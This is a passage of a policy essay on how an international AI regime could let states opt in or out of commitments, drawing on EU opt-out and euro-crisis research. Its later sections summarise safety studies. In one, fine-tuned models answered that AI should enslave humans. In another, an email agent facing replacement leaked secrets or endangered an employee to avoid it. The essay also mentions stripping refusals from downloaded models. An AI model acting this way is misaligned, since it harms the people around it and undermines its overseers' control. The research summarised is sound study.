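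Denmark had no such right to opt in, so it asked the EU for separate agreements that let it apply some of the laws its opt-out covered. The European Commission required that the agreements be exceptional, transitional and fully in the Community's interest, and that Denmark give up its opt-out in the long run. Adler-Nissen concludes that managing opt-outs day to day involved a retreat from national sovereignty. In 2008 she had made the stronger claim that opt-outs marginalised Britain and Denmark by giving them a bad image. Naurin and Lindahl's rankings contradict the claim about marginalisation, but they are compatible with her account of the effort that went into avoiding it.

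Behaviour also mattered during the euro crisis. For *Only if You Play by the Norms!*, Schilin (2023) interviewed 30 people who took part in or observed the finance ministers' negotiations. Representatives of non-euro countries usually stayed involved if they argued about policy constructively and helped to find a consensus. Those who did not could be excluded. Even holding the rotating presidency of the Council did not guarantee a seat. Poland held it in the second half of 2011, and its finance minister, Jacek Rostowski, joined one telephone conference of the euro ministers in July but was excluded from later meetings.

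Having many partners also doesn't guarantee that a government gets its way. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, compared what 28 governments wanted on 39 disputed issues between 2010 and 2015 with what they got. Network capital, economic size and votes made little difference. Governments did better if their position was near the middle or matched the Commission's. If the same applied to AI, C's unusual views would hurt it more in a debate on political speech than an opt-out from another commitment would.

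All this evidence comes from an organisation whose members negotiate about dozens of subjects every week. Danish diplomats could still be useful on fisheries after declining to take part in monetary policy. A regime for AI alone would give C fewer chances to be useful, so it might lose more influence by opting out.

### Britain's weak hand in 2015–16

Britain obtained its opt-out from the euro by threatening to block the Maastricht Treaty. In 2015 the prime minister, David Cameron, tried a different threat when he asked for changes to the terms of British membership and promised a referendum on leaving the EU. In theory the referendum should have helped him, since a negotiator whose voters may reject a poor deal can credibly ask for more.

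Kroll and Leuffen (2016), in *Ties that bind, can also strangle*, explain why it helped so little. In the earlier negotiations Britain could block changes the others wanted, but this time Britain wanted the change and any other member could block it. The other members also didn't all fear a British exit equally. Ireland and several northern countries wanted to keep a trading partner and ally, but some southern members could expect more influence in a union without one of its most market-friendly governments. Cameron expected resistance, so he kept his demands vague for months to avoid having to retreat from them in public.

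| What Britain wanted | What it got in February 2016 |
|---|---|
| A veto for non-euro countries over euro decisions | A right to have such decisions discussed by EU leaders |
| A "red card" with which national parliaments could stop EU laws | A pause for discussion if 55 per cent of parliaments objected within 12 weeks |
| Limits on in-work benefits for EU migrants, for up to 13 years | Limits for seven years, for new arrivals only |
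| No child benefit for children living abroad | Benefit adjusted to the country where the child lives |

Cameron also won an exemption from further political integration, which Kroll and Leuffen consider mainly symbolic. None of the terms took effect, because British voters chose to leave four months later.

The case suggests that a reluctant state should settle its exemptions before it signs. Until an AI regime exists, there are no rules, which suits C quite well. If the others need C's signature, C can therefore demand an opt-out from commitment 5, on religion, family and sexuality, as a condition of signing. If it signs first and asks later, it will need the consent of states that already have what they wanted.

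### Package deals

A state that wants something from the others can offer them something on another subject. In such a package deal, each side accepts a decision it dislikes in exchange for one it values more. For example, if A wants C to sign commitment 2 and C wants A to recognise its approvals of new models, each could agree to the other's request.

| Decision | Effect on A | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
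| C signs commitment 2 | +5 | −2 |
| A recognises C's approvals | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |

Voted on separately, each decision fails because one side loses. As a package, they leave both states better off.

Negotiators probably made trades of this kind during the euro crisis. Lundgren and colleagues found no overall winners, not even Germany, and concluded that governments had traded concessions within and across issues. France failed to keep the International Monetary Fund out of the first European rescue fund, but success was distributed fairly evenly over the full set of issues. The researchers inferred the trades from the outcomes of the negotiations, so they cannot show exactly who gave up what.

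À la carte choice makes these deals much harder. If every commitment is open to any state that wants it, C can sign the agreement on approvals and ignore the one on weapons, and A has nothing left to offer. Even if A insists on linking them, C could later withdraw from commitment 2 and keep the recognition, unless the drafters tie the two agreements together, which would make them a package.

Governments can still make deals across separate treaties. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms with Russia for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would help the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn. But Russia could bargain this way because Kyoto could not take effect without it, and B would rarely have that much leverage.

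A multi-speed regime keeps the package, since every state must eventually accept the full list, and it also lets states bargain over later dates and money. In a multi-tier regime, the core states can make deals with one another, but an outer state has little to offer because the core does not need its consent.

Losing package deals is not always bad. A could use one to push through commitment 5, as rich countries did with intellectual property in the 1990s. C would have good reason to prefer a menu, and so might anyone who thinks states should not bargain over their views on marriage.

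### Leverage over AI developers

The members of a regime also bargain with companies. A developer that faces a new rule in one region can follow it everywhere, make a separate version for that region, or keep the product out. Several developers have delayed or withheld products in Europe, mostly because of privacy and competition law.

| Product | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator |
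| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its release in 180 other countries and territories |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences of 2024 and 2025 excluded EU companies and residents |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones |

Regulators succeeded most clearly with ChatGPT and Bard. ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI added an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Google gave Bard users more information and control after the Irish regulator raised questions. Both companies wanted access to the European market and could make the changes cheaply.

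Meta, by contrast, withheld its image-processing models from Europe, blaming the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment, but still offered text-only versions. Europeans could still use products that foreign companies had built with the withheld models. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for its delay. These explanations deserve some caution, because a company that wants a weaker law has a motive to make the law's effects visible. But European developers did have to do without the products.

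A dispute about values can make a company give up even a very large market. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and moved the service to Hong Kong, although Microsoft's search engine stayed and complied. If A demanded that chatbots follow a particular view of the family, some developers might leave for similar reasons.

Market size still matters in most cases, and it depends on the model the regime follows. Suppose a developer earns 40 a year in A, 10 in B and 25 in C, and passing an independent test for weapons knowledge costs it 45 a year.

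| Arrangement | Earnings that depend on the test | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| All three states require the test | 75 | Take it |
| Multi-speed: A now, B from 2030, C from 2035 | 40, then 50, then 75 | Perhaps stay away until 2030 |
| Multi-tier: B applies A's rule, C stays outside | 50 | Take it |
| À la carte: only A chooses the rule | 40 | Leave A |

The multi-speed regime does better than the table suggests if its dates are credible. A developer that expects to need the test in 2030 may prefer to prepare early, particularly if most of the cost is one-time. If it expects the dates to be postponed, as they were under the AI Act, it can wait and lobby. In the multi-tier regime, B's small market decides the outcome, although B has no vote on the test. B could ask for a vote in return, and A would be wise to consider it.

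Under an à la carte arrangement, the cost of separate inspections would also give a developer more reason to leave a small market. But a menu lets A require only what matters most to it, and a shorter list of requirements costs the developer less to meet.

The arithmetic leaves out competition. If one developer leaves A, a rival can take over its customers there, so the threat to leave is strongest when only one or two companies can supply what people want. It also leaves out effects abroad. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how European rules often spread around the world because companies find it cheaper to make one product for everybody. This "Brussels effect", as she called it, depends on how hard it is to sell different versions of a product in different markets. Developers can adapt a chatbot's answers about politics or religion to each country fairly easily, so A's rules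 on these subjects would probably not change the answers given elsewhere. A's rules on safety training are more likely to spread, because retraining a large model for each market is expensive. But if a developer can easily switch off a safeguard in C, A's market gives it no reason to leave the safeguard on there.

### Large countries outside the regime

A government whose companies face foreign rules may retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. Less than two weeks later the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. The EU may have been harder to deter because its market is larger, although a new tax is also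 easier to drop than an established competition law.

The EU negotiates on trade as a single body, which prevents other countries from making separate deals with its members. An AI regime would have this protection only if its members agreed to negotiate together. Under an à la carte arrangement, the few states that had signed a disputed rule would face outside pressure over it alone, since the others would have no duty to defend a commitment they had not accepted. In a tiered regime, the core could negotiate as a group, but a large outsider could offer B chips or cheap models in return for dropping the core's test, and the developer in the example would then have a reason to leave A. In a multi-speed regime, the same outsider would do better to approach B before 2030, when B's duty to require the test would take effect.

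## What membership means under each model

If B had until 2030 to require the test, it would belong to the regime for years without applying one of its main rules. Whether it would be a full member during that time depends on what membership includes. Membership has at least four parts: duties, benefits, a vote, and a claim to equal treatment. States that join an organisation normally get all four at once, but differentiation can separate them.

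### Duties, benefits, votes and standing

Equal treatment is the vaguest of the four. Roughly, a state is treated equally if the others judge it by the criteria they apply to themselves and give it reasons when they refuse it something. Politicians call a state that isn't treated this way a second-class member, even if it has many legal rights.

The table is based on a multi-speed treaty that gives latecomers a vote from the start, as the Montreal Protocol did. In the multi-tier regime, B and C accept only the two safety rules. In the à la carte regime, they have the crossed lists from the running example.

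| Model | State | Duties | Benefits | Vote | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed | B | All five, some later | All, some later | On everything | Kept if the dates hold |
| Multi-speed | C | All five, including one it rejects | All, some later | On everything | Kept, if C gives in on commitment 5 |
| Multi-tier | B | Commitments 1 and 2 | What the core chooses to share | None, but B may comment | Lost in most decisions |
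| Multi-tier | C | Commitments 1 and 2 | What the core chooses to share | None, but C may comment | Lost in most decisions, perhaps willingly |
| À la carte | B | Commitments 1, 2 and 4 | Those tied to 1, 2 and 4 | In three agreements | Kept in law |
| À la carte | C | Commitments 1, 3 and 5 | Those tied to 1, 3 and 5 | In three agreements | Kept in law |

The à la carte model does well here, but A would vote in all five agreements and so shape more of the regime than B or C. C would have little reason to complain, since it could sign the other two agreements at any time. B would have a stronger complaint if it stayed out only because it lacked inspectors.

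A state can also take part without voting. Lavenex and Križić (2019), in *Conceptualising Differentiated Integration*, separate how far a policy binds a state from how far the state participates in running it. At each of six stages, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, a state may have full rights, an observer's right to speak, a right to be consulted, or no rights. B might therefore have no vote on the pathogen tests but still propose topics, run some of the tests in its own languages and help to judge whether they worked. This role could be more useful to B than a vote it would usually lose.

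Frank Schimmelfennig has proposed a sharper division of membership for an enlarged EU. Candidates committed to the EU's values could join quickly, without a veto or a European commissioner, and take part only in the policies they can manage. Stefan Telle objects in The Loop that differences in institutional rights are more damaging than differences in policy. He fears that full and partial members might come to differ more than partial members and non-members do. Some existing members might also "opt down", accepting fewer rights in return for fewer duties. Telle's objection seems reasonable, because a state outside one policy still has a say on the others, whereas a state without a veto has less influence in every field that requires unanimity.

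### Who votes on a rule that binds only some members

In enhanced cooperation, member states outside the group may join the debate but not vote, according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. Under *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), only the participants' votes count towards unanimity. The participants also bear the costs, apart from the institutions' administrative expenses, unless all the members agree otherwise. Outsiders do vote on whether the group may go ahead, because the Council as a whole makes that decision.

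Letting only participants vote works well when a law's effects stay among them. If five states adopt common rules on divorce for their own courts, a sixth has no obvious reason to vote on them. The rule works less well when the effects cross borders. Suppose an AI regime has nine members and five of them adopt a test for political even-handedness. Four of the five want a strict version and one wants a mild one. The four members outside the test also want a mild version, because their developers sell to the five.

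- If all nine vote, the mild version wins by 5 to 4. States that will never apply the test have determined how strict it is.
- If only the participants vote, the strict version wins by 4 to 1. The outsiders' developers must then meet it or lose customers.

In 2013 the Council allowed eleven EU members to work together on a tax on financial transactions. Under the European Commission's proposal, two banks in London trading shares in a German company would have owed the tax, although Britain was not taking part. Britain challenged the authorisation at the EU's Court of Justice. In 2014 the court dismissed the case because the eleven had not yet adopted a tax whose effects it could examine. The eleven never agreed on one, so the court did not have to decide how much harm to outsiders is too much.

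*Differentiated integration as a fair scheme of cooperation* (Bellamy and Kröger, 2021) draws on a principle from democratic theory that only people with an equal stake in a shared good should have an equal say over it. Applied here, the principle supports denying outsiders a vote on rules that barely affect them, but giving them one on commitment 2. C's people have as much to lose from a mass-casualty weapon as A's, so they have an equal stake in the test that might prevent one. But if C could vote on the test without applying it, C would have even less reason to sign.

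A compromise would give outsiders more than a right to speak, but not a vote. For example, participants might have to answer an outsider's objections in writing, or wait six months before applying a rule that affects foreign developers. An outsider could use the six months to make its case or prepare its companies, but could not block the rule.

In *Flexible Europe* (Bellamy, Kröger and Lorimer 2022), party politicians from seven EU countries mostly accepted the existing division between speaking and voting as fair. They thought that all governments should have a say but only participating ones should vote. In the European Parliament, however, they wanted every member to vote on every policy, regardless of where it applied. Bellamy and Kröger had taken a stricter view in an earlier article, where they would consult outsiders on decisions about the euro but give them no vote, either among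 governments or in the Parliament.

### When an exemption or exclusion is fair

Bellamy and Kröger base their account of fairness on the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a scheme of cooperation is fair if everyone in it can accept its rules as a way of treating them as free and equal. Such rules must be impartial between reasonable ways of life, and everyone who does their part must benefit.

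Their conditions concern both how states agree on a difference and what it does to them. Together, the article and the later book require the following:

- All members consent to an exemption or exclusion when they negotiate a treaty, or a state declines to join a group formed under common rules.
- Participants consult outsiders and leave them a real prospect of joining.
- No government opts out of democracy or basic rights.
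- An exclusion does not leave the excluded state worse off than it is now.
- An opt-out does not leave the participants worse off than they are now.
- Neither of them erodes public goods, such as a clean environment, or shared resources, such as fish stocks.

C could opt out of commitment 5, on religion, family and sexuality, and easily meet these conditions, because the people of A and B would lose very little. Opting out of commitment 2 would probably fail the last condition, because C's developers could build a model that endangers everyone. Whether a state may refuse a commitment therefore depends partly on what its companies can build.

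B's exclusion from the library of pathogen tests is harder to judge. B has no access today, so keeping it out leaves it no worse off. But if A's developers used the library to earn a safety certificate and foreign customers began to insist on one, B's developers would lose existing business and the exclusion would become unfair. If B merely failed to gain, the exclusion would remain fair even as A moved further ahead, because Bellamy and Kröger allow a club to widen the gap between member and non-member states.

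That is a low standard, and Bellamy and Kröger also describe a stricter one that considers citizens instead of states. By this standard, richer members may go ahead without poorer ones if doing so creates a larger surplus than waiting would, if they share the surplus so that the poorer members end up better off, and if they help them join later. Bellamy and Kröger want to combine the two standards because the EU is a union of both peoples and individual citizens. An AI regime would be mainly an agreement between governments, so A could argue that the weaker standard applies. B would point out that its citizens face the same risks from AI as A's do.

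The condition on basic rights could cause trouble in an AI regime. Bellamy and colleagues say in *Flexible Europe* that the EU may exclude governments that undermine democracy from decisions in the Council and reduce their funding. The EU at least has a treaty article that lists its basic values. If A added its norms on the family to an equivalent list for AI, C could lose its vote for holding an opinion that the states were supposed to be negotiating about.

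### Rules that outsiders had no part in making

A regime could meet all these conditions and still leave outsiders living under other people's rules. Eriksen (2018), in *Political differentiation and the problem of dominance*, regards this as a loss of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, whether or not anyone uses it. Eriksen finds this too narrow because he thinks people are politically free only if they can help write the laws they live under. In his view, people are also dominated when they have no influence on decisions that affect them.

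Eriksen's examples include both EU members and outsiders. In the euro crisis, debtor countries belonged to the currency union but had almost no bargaining power and had to accept their creditors' loan conditions. Norway must apply single-market rules without a vote on them. Switzerland has a more à la carte arrangement, with over 120 separate agreements, and is formally freer to choose. But Eriksen concludes that its position differs little from Norway's in practice, because Switzerland has long voluntarily adapted its laws to the EU's to protect its market access. À la carte choice therefore does not guarantee independence when the other side controls something a state badly needs.

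John Erik Fossum, quoted by Bellamy and Kröger, has described differentiation as a deeply political process with winners and losers. But Fossum and Góra (2023), in *Report on differentiation, dominance and democracy*, do not treat every difference as domination. Their project set out to identify which forms of differentiation lead to domination and which are compatible with democracy.

The most common reply to Eriksen is that a state exercises its freedom by staying out only if it chooses to do so. Telle and colleagues, who reason this way, expect voluntary opt-outs to strengthen self-determination however long they last, and involuntary ones to weaken it, especially if they are permanent or harm the excluded state. On this view, C would have no complaint about commitment 5, but B would have one about the library.

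Eriksen anticipates this reply and calls the Norwegian and Swiss cases "self-incurred dominance". Both countries could have sought full membership but preferred market access without a vote. Following Immanuel Kant, Eriksen holds that freedom may be limited only for the sake of freedom, so an economic benefit cannot justify the bargain. He adds that a country cannot easily leave such an arrangement because losing the market would cost too much.

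This seems too strict. Norwegian voters may reasonably have thought that a small country would often lose votes in Brussels anyway. But Eriksen is right that consent means less when all the options are poor. If C could vote on the mutual recognition of approvals only by accepting commitment 5, its decision to stay out would be legally voluntary but partly forced. One could test how voluntary an opt-out is by asking whether the state would still want it if the others dropped the condition it objects to.

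Domination is a minority concern among specialists. Kröger and Loughran surveyed 95 academics for *The benefits and risks for the EU of 'differentiated integration'* and asked them to rate differentiation from 0 to 10. About 54 per cent gave it at least 7, and 16 per cent gave it 3 or less. Unfavourable scores were more than twice as common in eastern Europe (29 per cent) as in western Europe (12 per cent). Of the roughly fifteen opponents, 73 per cent worried about divisions between states, 43 per cent about unequal rights, and 29 per cent, or only about four people, about domination.

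### What citizens and politicians think

In countries with a lot of experience of differentiation, people judged lasting treaty opt-outs more favourably than multi-speed integration, even though multi-speed differences are meant to be temporary. Winzen and Schimmelfennig report this in *National Differentiation Experience and Citizen Support for Differentiated Integration*, using a 2020 survey in 14 countries and older Eurobarometer data.

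Eurobarometer has asked about a "two-speed Europe" by asking whether countries that are ready to develop a common policy further should do so without waiting for the others, or should wait until all members are ready. Neither answer specifies whether the slower countries must catch up, so some respondents who rejected "two speeds" may have been rejecting a permanent divide.

Winzen and Schimmelfennig suggest that people in countries with opt-outs may fear that a multi-speed Europe would eventually end their exemptions. In newer member states, they suggest, people remember transitional arrangements that the older members imposed on them, often against their will. People in a country like C might therefore dislike multi-speed because it could end their exemptions, and people in a country like B because of how other members treat them during the transition.

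Telle and colleagues studied politicians instead of the public. Researchers in each of the 27 member states searched government programmes, leaders' speeches and parliamentary debates, mostly from 2004 to 2019, for terms such as "two-speed Europe", "core Europe" and "concentric circles". When a member of a governing party had made the reference, the researchers coded it as positive, neutral or negative. They then gave each country two overall scores, one for temporary and one for permanent differentiation, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

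| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary (26 states) | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Permanent (24 states) | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |

No country was very positive about either temporary or permanent differences, and none was positive about both. The averages for the two are too close to show a preference. Smaller states tended to prefer temporary differences and larger states permanent ones, but Germany, the largest, was very negative about permanent differences because it saw them as a threat to the EU's unity.

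Countries that had chosen to stay out of a policy were no keener on permanent differentiation than other countries. They wanted the exemption but feared losing influence. A week after Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, Niall Collins, a member of parliament for the governing party, warned of "second-class membership of Europe in a slower lane". Sweden scored positively on permanent differentiation, but mainly because it wanted to be in the core.

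The scores have some weaknesses. Politicians rarely discussed the subject, so many governments may not have had a settled view. Each score combines governments of different parties over about fifteen years. Denmark, the country with the most to say about opt-outs, has no score in the published table. Because the study merges multi-tier and à la carte, it cannot show whether politicians would rather have a lower tier of membership or choose which parts to join.

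Bulgaria and Romania were the only countries very negative about both types. Romania's politicians came to see the long wait for Schengen as a sign of distrust. In 2017 President Klaus Iohannis accepted projects that some countries start and all can later join, but only as a transitional phase and an exception. Croatia was also outside Schengen and the euro, yet its governing party spoke favourably of multi-speed. Its prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said Croatia was at an early stage of its evaluation and still had many criteria to meet. The three countries had a similar legal status, but the Croatian government thought it could end its exclusion by its own efforts.

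People can resent a temporary difference more than a permanent one, partly because a delay implies that a country is not yet good enough, and others usually decide when it is. If the country has met the conditions and is still waiting, the official reason for the delay becomes less believable each year. A country that negotiated a permanent opt-out made the decision itself, and nobody keeps checking whether it is ready to join.

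But in the EU, older members imposed most of the delays on new ones and chose most of the permanent opt-outs for themselves, so the two studies cannot fully separate the effect of an exception's duration from the effect of having chosen it. A member placed permanently in an outer circle without being asked would probably resent that more than any delay. Hungary's government, for instance, associated a permanent core with second-class membership but saw the multi-speed model as useful flexibility.

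The Croatian case is the more useful one for an AI regime. B might accept a delay calmly if the treaty listed the requirements for its laboratory, an independent body inspected the laboratory, and access followed automatically once it passed.

### People who use a model from abroad

In all the European cases, foreign rules reach people through their own state. Norwegians live under the EU's product standards because their government has adopted them. AI can bypass the state. If A's developers train a model to follow commitment 5, anyone in C who uses it encounters A's norms on marriage, even though C's parliament hasn't voted for any of them. Conversely, B could have a full vote on all five commitments while most of its people used a model from C that followed only three. A list of members would then show which governments had a say, but not whose values people encountered when they used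 AI.

It is debatable whether this amounts to domination. Eriksen lists six signs of it: unauthorised power, exclusion of affected people from decisions, a system they find unjust but cannot change, a lack of transparency, weak bargaining power, and unreasonably burdensome exit. Someone in C who asks a foreign chatbot for advice about a wedding may well encounter the first five. But exit is easy if there are other chatbots, and Eriksen is mainly concerned with power over people's rights and duties, which a disappointing answer does not affect.

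The case is different if an organisation uses the model on people who did not choose it. If B's benefits office relied on A's model to assess claims, a claimant could not switch to another one, and the result would affect her legal rights. B's government would still be responsible, because it chose the model. But if only A offered a model that worked well in B's languages, that choice would be little freer than Norway's choice about the single market.

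One response would be to extend the duty to consult outsiders. If millions of people in C used A's models, A could consult C before changing the rules on what those models may say, even if C had signed nothing. But C's government may not represent the people who use the models. Some of them may like a foreign chatbot because it discusses sexuality more openly than C's media, and their government might use any influence it gained to stop that discussion. EU citizens have a second way to be heard because they can elect members of the European Parliament as well as their national governments, but a regime made up only of states would offer C's users no such alternative.

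## Which model suits which AI commitments

Whether people in C have to live with A's norms on the family depends partly on engineering. If developers can make a model follow one set of norms in A and another in C, a regime can leave commitment 5 to each state. Otherwise everyone who uses the model gets the same values, whatever their government signed.

### Can one model follow several sets of values?

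A developer can adapt a model to a country in three ways. The cheapest is to give the model an instruction before every conversation, such as to respect local customs. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and users can sometimes get it to ignore the instruction. The second is regional settings, which work outside the model. The service checks the user's location and blocks some answers or adds a notice, but users can avoid this by hiding their location. The third, fine-tuning, changes the model most. The developer trains the finished model further on examples of the answers it wants, which produces a separate version for that country.

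Prompting a model for a particular country's culture can bring its answers slightly closer to that culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far the answers of eight models were from the cultural profiles of six countries, and found that such prompts reduced the total distance for seven of the models. But the United States remained the best match by far, with or without the prompts, and Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Large did not match any of the six countries closely.

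Fine-tuning achieved more in *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on a survey of values in 92 countries, choosing 100 representative respondents from each of 20. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, with one reply that the person would probably prefer and one that they would not, producing about 500,000 examples. *PLURAL* used these to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It tested the results against a different survey, of middle managers, which scores societies on nine dimensions such as acceptance of hierarchy.

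Training reduced the model's average error by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). Just telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, too little to be statistically significant. In blind comparisons, people from India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country about two-thirds of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not significant.

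The adapted versions were still much more alike than the countries are, and kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between countries. Another training method kept 30 per cent, so the choice of method seems to partly explain the low figure. Answers on equality between men and women barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's existing safety training may interfere, because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Commitment 5 covers this kind of subject, so C may find a foreign model hardest to adapt on the subjects it cares about most.

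Changing one value may also disturb others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The share was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. No similar effect appeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that a model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as from its content.

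That control experiment is somewhat reassuring for regional versions. A model trained to explain marriage under C's law, using examples that openly present it as C's law, may change less in other respects than a model trained to slant its answers covertly. This is only an inference, because the experiments did not involve religious or family norms.

Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found it fairly predictable, because questions closer to the training material drew more harmful answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one component inside the model during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour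 from 27.7 per cent to zero. If these findings also hold for ordinary cultural differences, testers will know where to look for side effects, and developers may be able to contain them.

What a model has already learned also affects how far a lesson spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set of documents attributed them to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American culture. After identical training on cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Developers also write documents of this kind for their commercial models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends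 its model Claude to have, and plays a large part in Claude's training. Teaching a model both C's view of the family and C's reasons for it might therefore also change how the model discusses elections, the subject of commitment 4.

Safety training often does not spread as far as developers want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on scenarios much like those in a test of whether an AI would resort to blackmail or sabotage. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to give people careful, reasoned advice about ethical dilemmas carried over to new situations better. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model which refuses to help with weapons in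 one language or setting will refuse in all the others.

### Regional versions and downloadable models

OpenAI allows regional differences within limits. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for how models should behave, lets localization override only principles at the "guideline" level, except where a law requires more. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localization of ChatGPT may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces an omission, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. Some limits apply to every version, including those made for governments, such as the bans on enabling weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance.

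*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) appeared on the day OpenAI published that explanation. It describes a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available there. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts covers products it offers directly to consumers, so it might not apply to a government version. OpenAI bans manipulation in all versions, but it decides for itself what counts as manipulation.

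Other regional versions are less controversial. A pilot for students in Estonia adapts ChatGPT to the national curriculum. OpenAI wants to begin its programme with ten projects for individual countries or regions. Albergotti explains that developers can keep the cost down by further training an existing model instead of building a new one.

All these arrangements depend on the developer controlling the model. Once people can download it, they can run it without the developer's instructions or regional settings and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Albergotti expects models that fit on a smartphone to be harder for governments to control than social media, especially if dissidents pass around their own versions. For commitment 5, this mainly weakens C's power over its own citizens, who could ask a downloaded model about sexuality even if C had banned the topic. For commitment 2, someone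 in B who removed the refusals from a capable model could endanger people in every state.

### The five commitments

| Commitment | Why states differ | Would one state's absence harm the others? | Can it vary by place? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correction and shutdown | Mostly capacity to inspect | Yes, if it has advanced developers | No | Common core, with later dates for inspections |
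| 2. No help with mass-casualty weapons | Capacity to test, and the temptation to free-ride | Yes, if people abroad can use its models | No | Common core, with later dates for tests |
| 3. Disclosure | Mild conviction | A little | Yes | À la carte |
| 4. Political even-handedness | Capacity in B, conviction in C | Only if its models are popular abroad | Yes, and the tests must | À la carte, with later dates for B |
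| 5. Religion, family, sexuality | Conviction | Very little | Yes, as far as training allows | À la carte, or no common rule |

Few governments object to people being able to correct an AI system or switch it off, but they differ in their ability to check that a system allows this. A developer's assurance is not enough, as Li and colleagues found in a test where an AI agent handling a company's email discovered that it might be replaced. The agent could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Two open models misbehaved in 68 and 54 per cent of cases. The rates fell to 5 and 7 per cent after training that first explained the intended rules and then gave examples of following them.

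The rule on correction and shutdown should be the same in every country, because a system that resists shutdown in country C can still act in country A through the internet. The rule therefore belongs in the common core and should bind everyone from the first day, while country B gets until a fixed date to set up inspections. Until then, A's inspectors could cover B, so that developers gain nothing by moving there. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares such moves to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax.

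A more serious objection is that the commitment requires "humans" to have control without specifying which humans. If A's developers run the AI systems in B's hospitals, the power to shut those systems down is also power over B. The treaty would have to give B the right to switch off systems in its territory and limit A's right to switch them off from abroad.

On weapons, B lacks the means to test and C would rather let others pay for safety. The prohibition should also take effect immediately, with later deadlines only for testing. Access could vary somewhat between users, but not between countries. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses to modules that can be switched on or off. In principle, a vetted vaccine laboratory in B could then use knowledge that stays hidden from the public. B would want to know who decides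 which laboratories qualify.

C may not sign a core rule on weapons. A minimum participation rule would stop the treaty from taking effect without C, but it would not make C join. A's best option is probably a package deal that offers recognition of C's approvals in return for commitment 2 alone. If A used the same offer to seek C's signature on political speech or the family, it could lose the agreement that matters most.

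Disclosure is easy to make optional. A service can show a label in A and leave it out in C, and the people who go without it are mostly C's own. The main weakness is cross-border fraud, such as a bot in C that phones pensioners in A and pretends to be human. A can apply its law to calls received in A, but it will struggle to collect a fine from a fraudster abroad. Disclosure should still stay out of the core, even though the rule is popular and costs little, because C regards disclosure as its own business. Requiring it could lose C's signature on commitment 2, which matters more.

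Since political even-handedness needs a different test in each country, B could join with a later deadline for tests in its own languages, and C could stay out. But governments that want chatbots to favour them are the most likely to stay out, so the rule would be missing where people most need it. The Emirati project suggests there is demand for chatbots of this kind.

No treaty can force those governments to sign, but the negotiators could split the commitment in two. Each state would decide what models may tell its own people about politics, and all of them would promise that their developers will not slant what models tell people in other countries about those countries' elections. C might accept this, since it would want the same protection from A. The promise would also help B if most of its people used C's models. Negotiators could add it to the core alongside the two safety rules.

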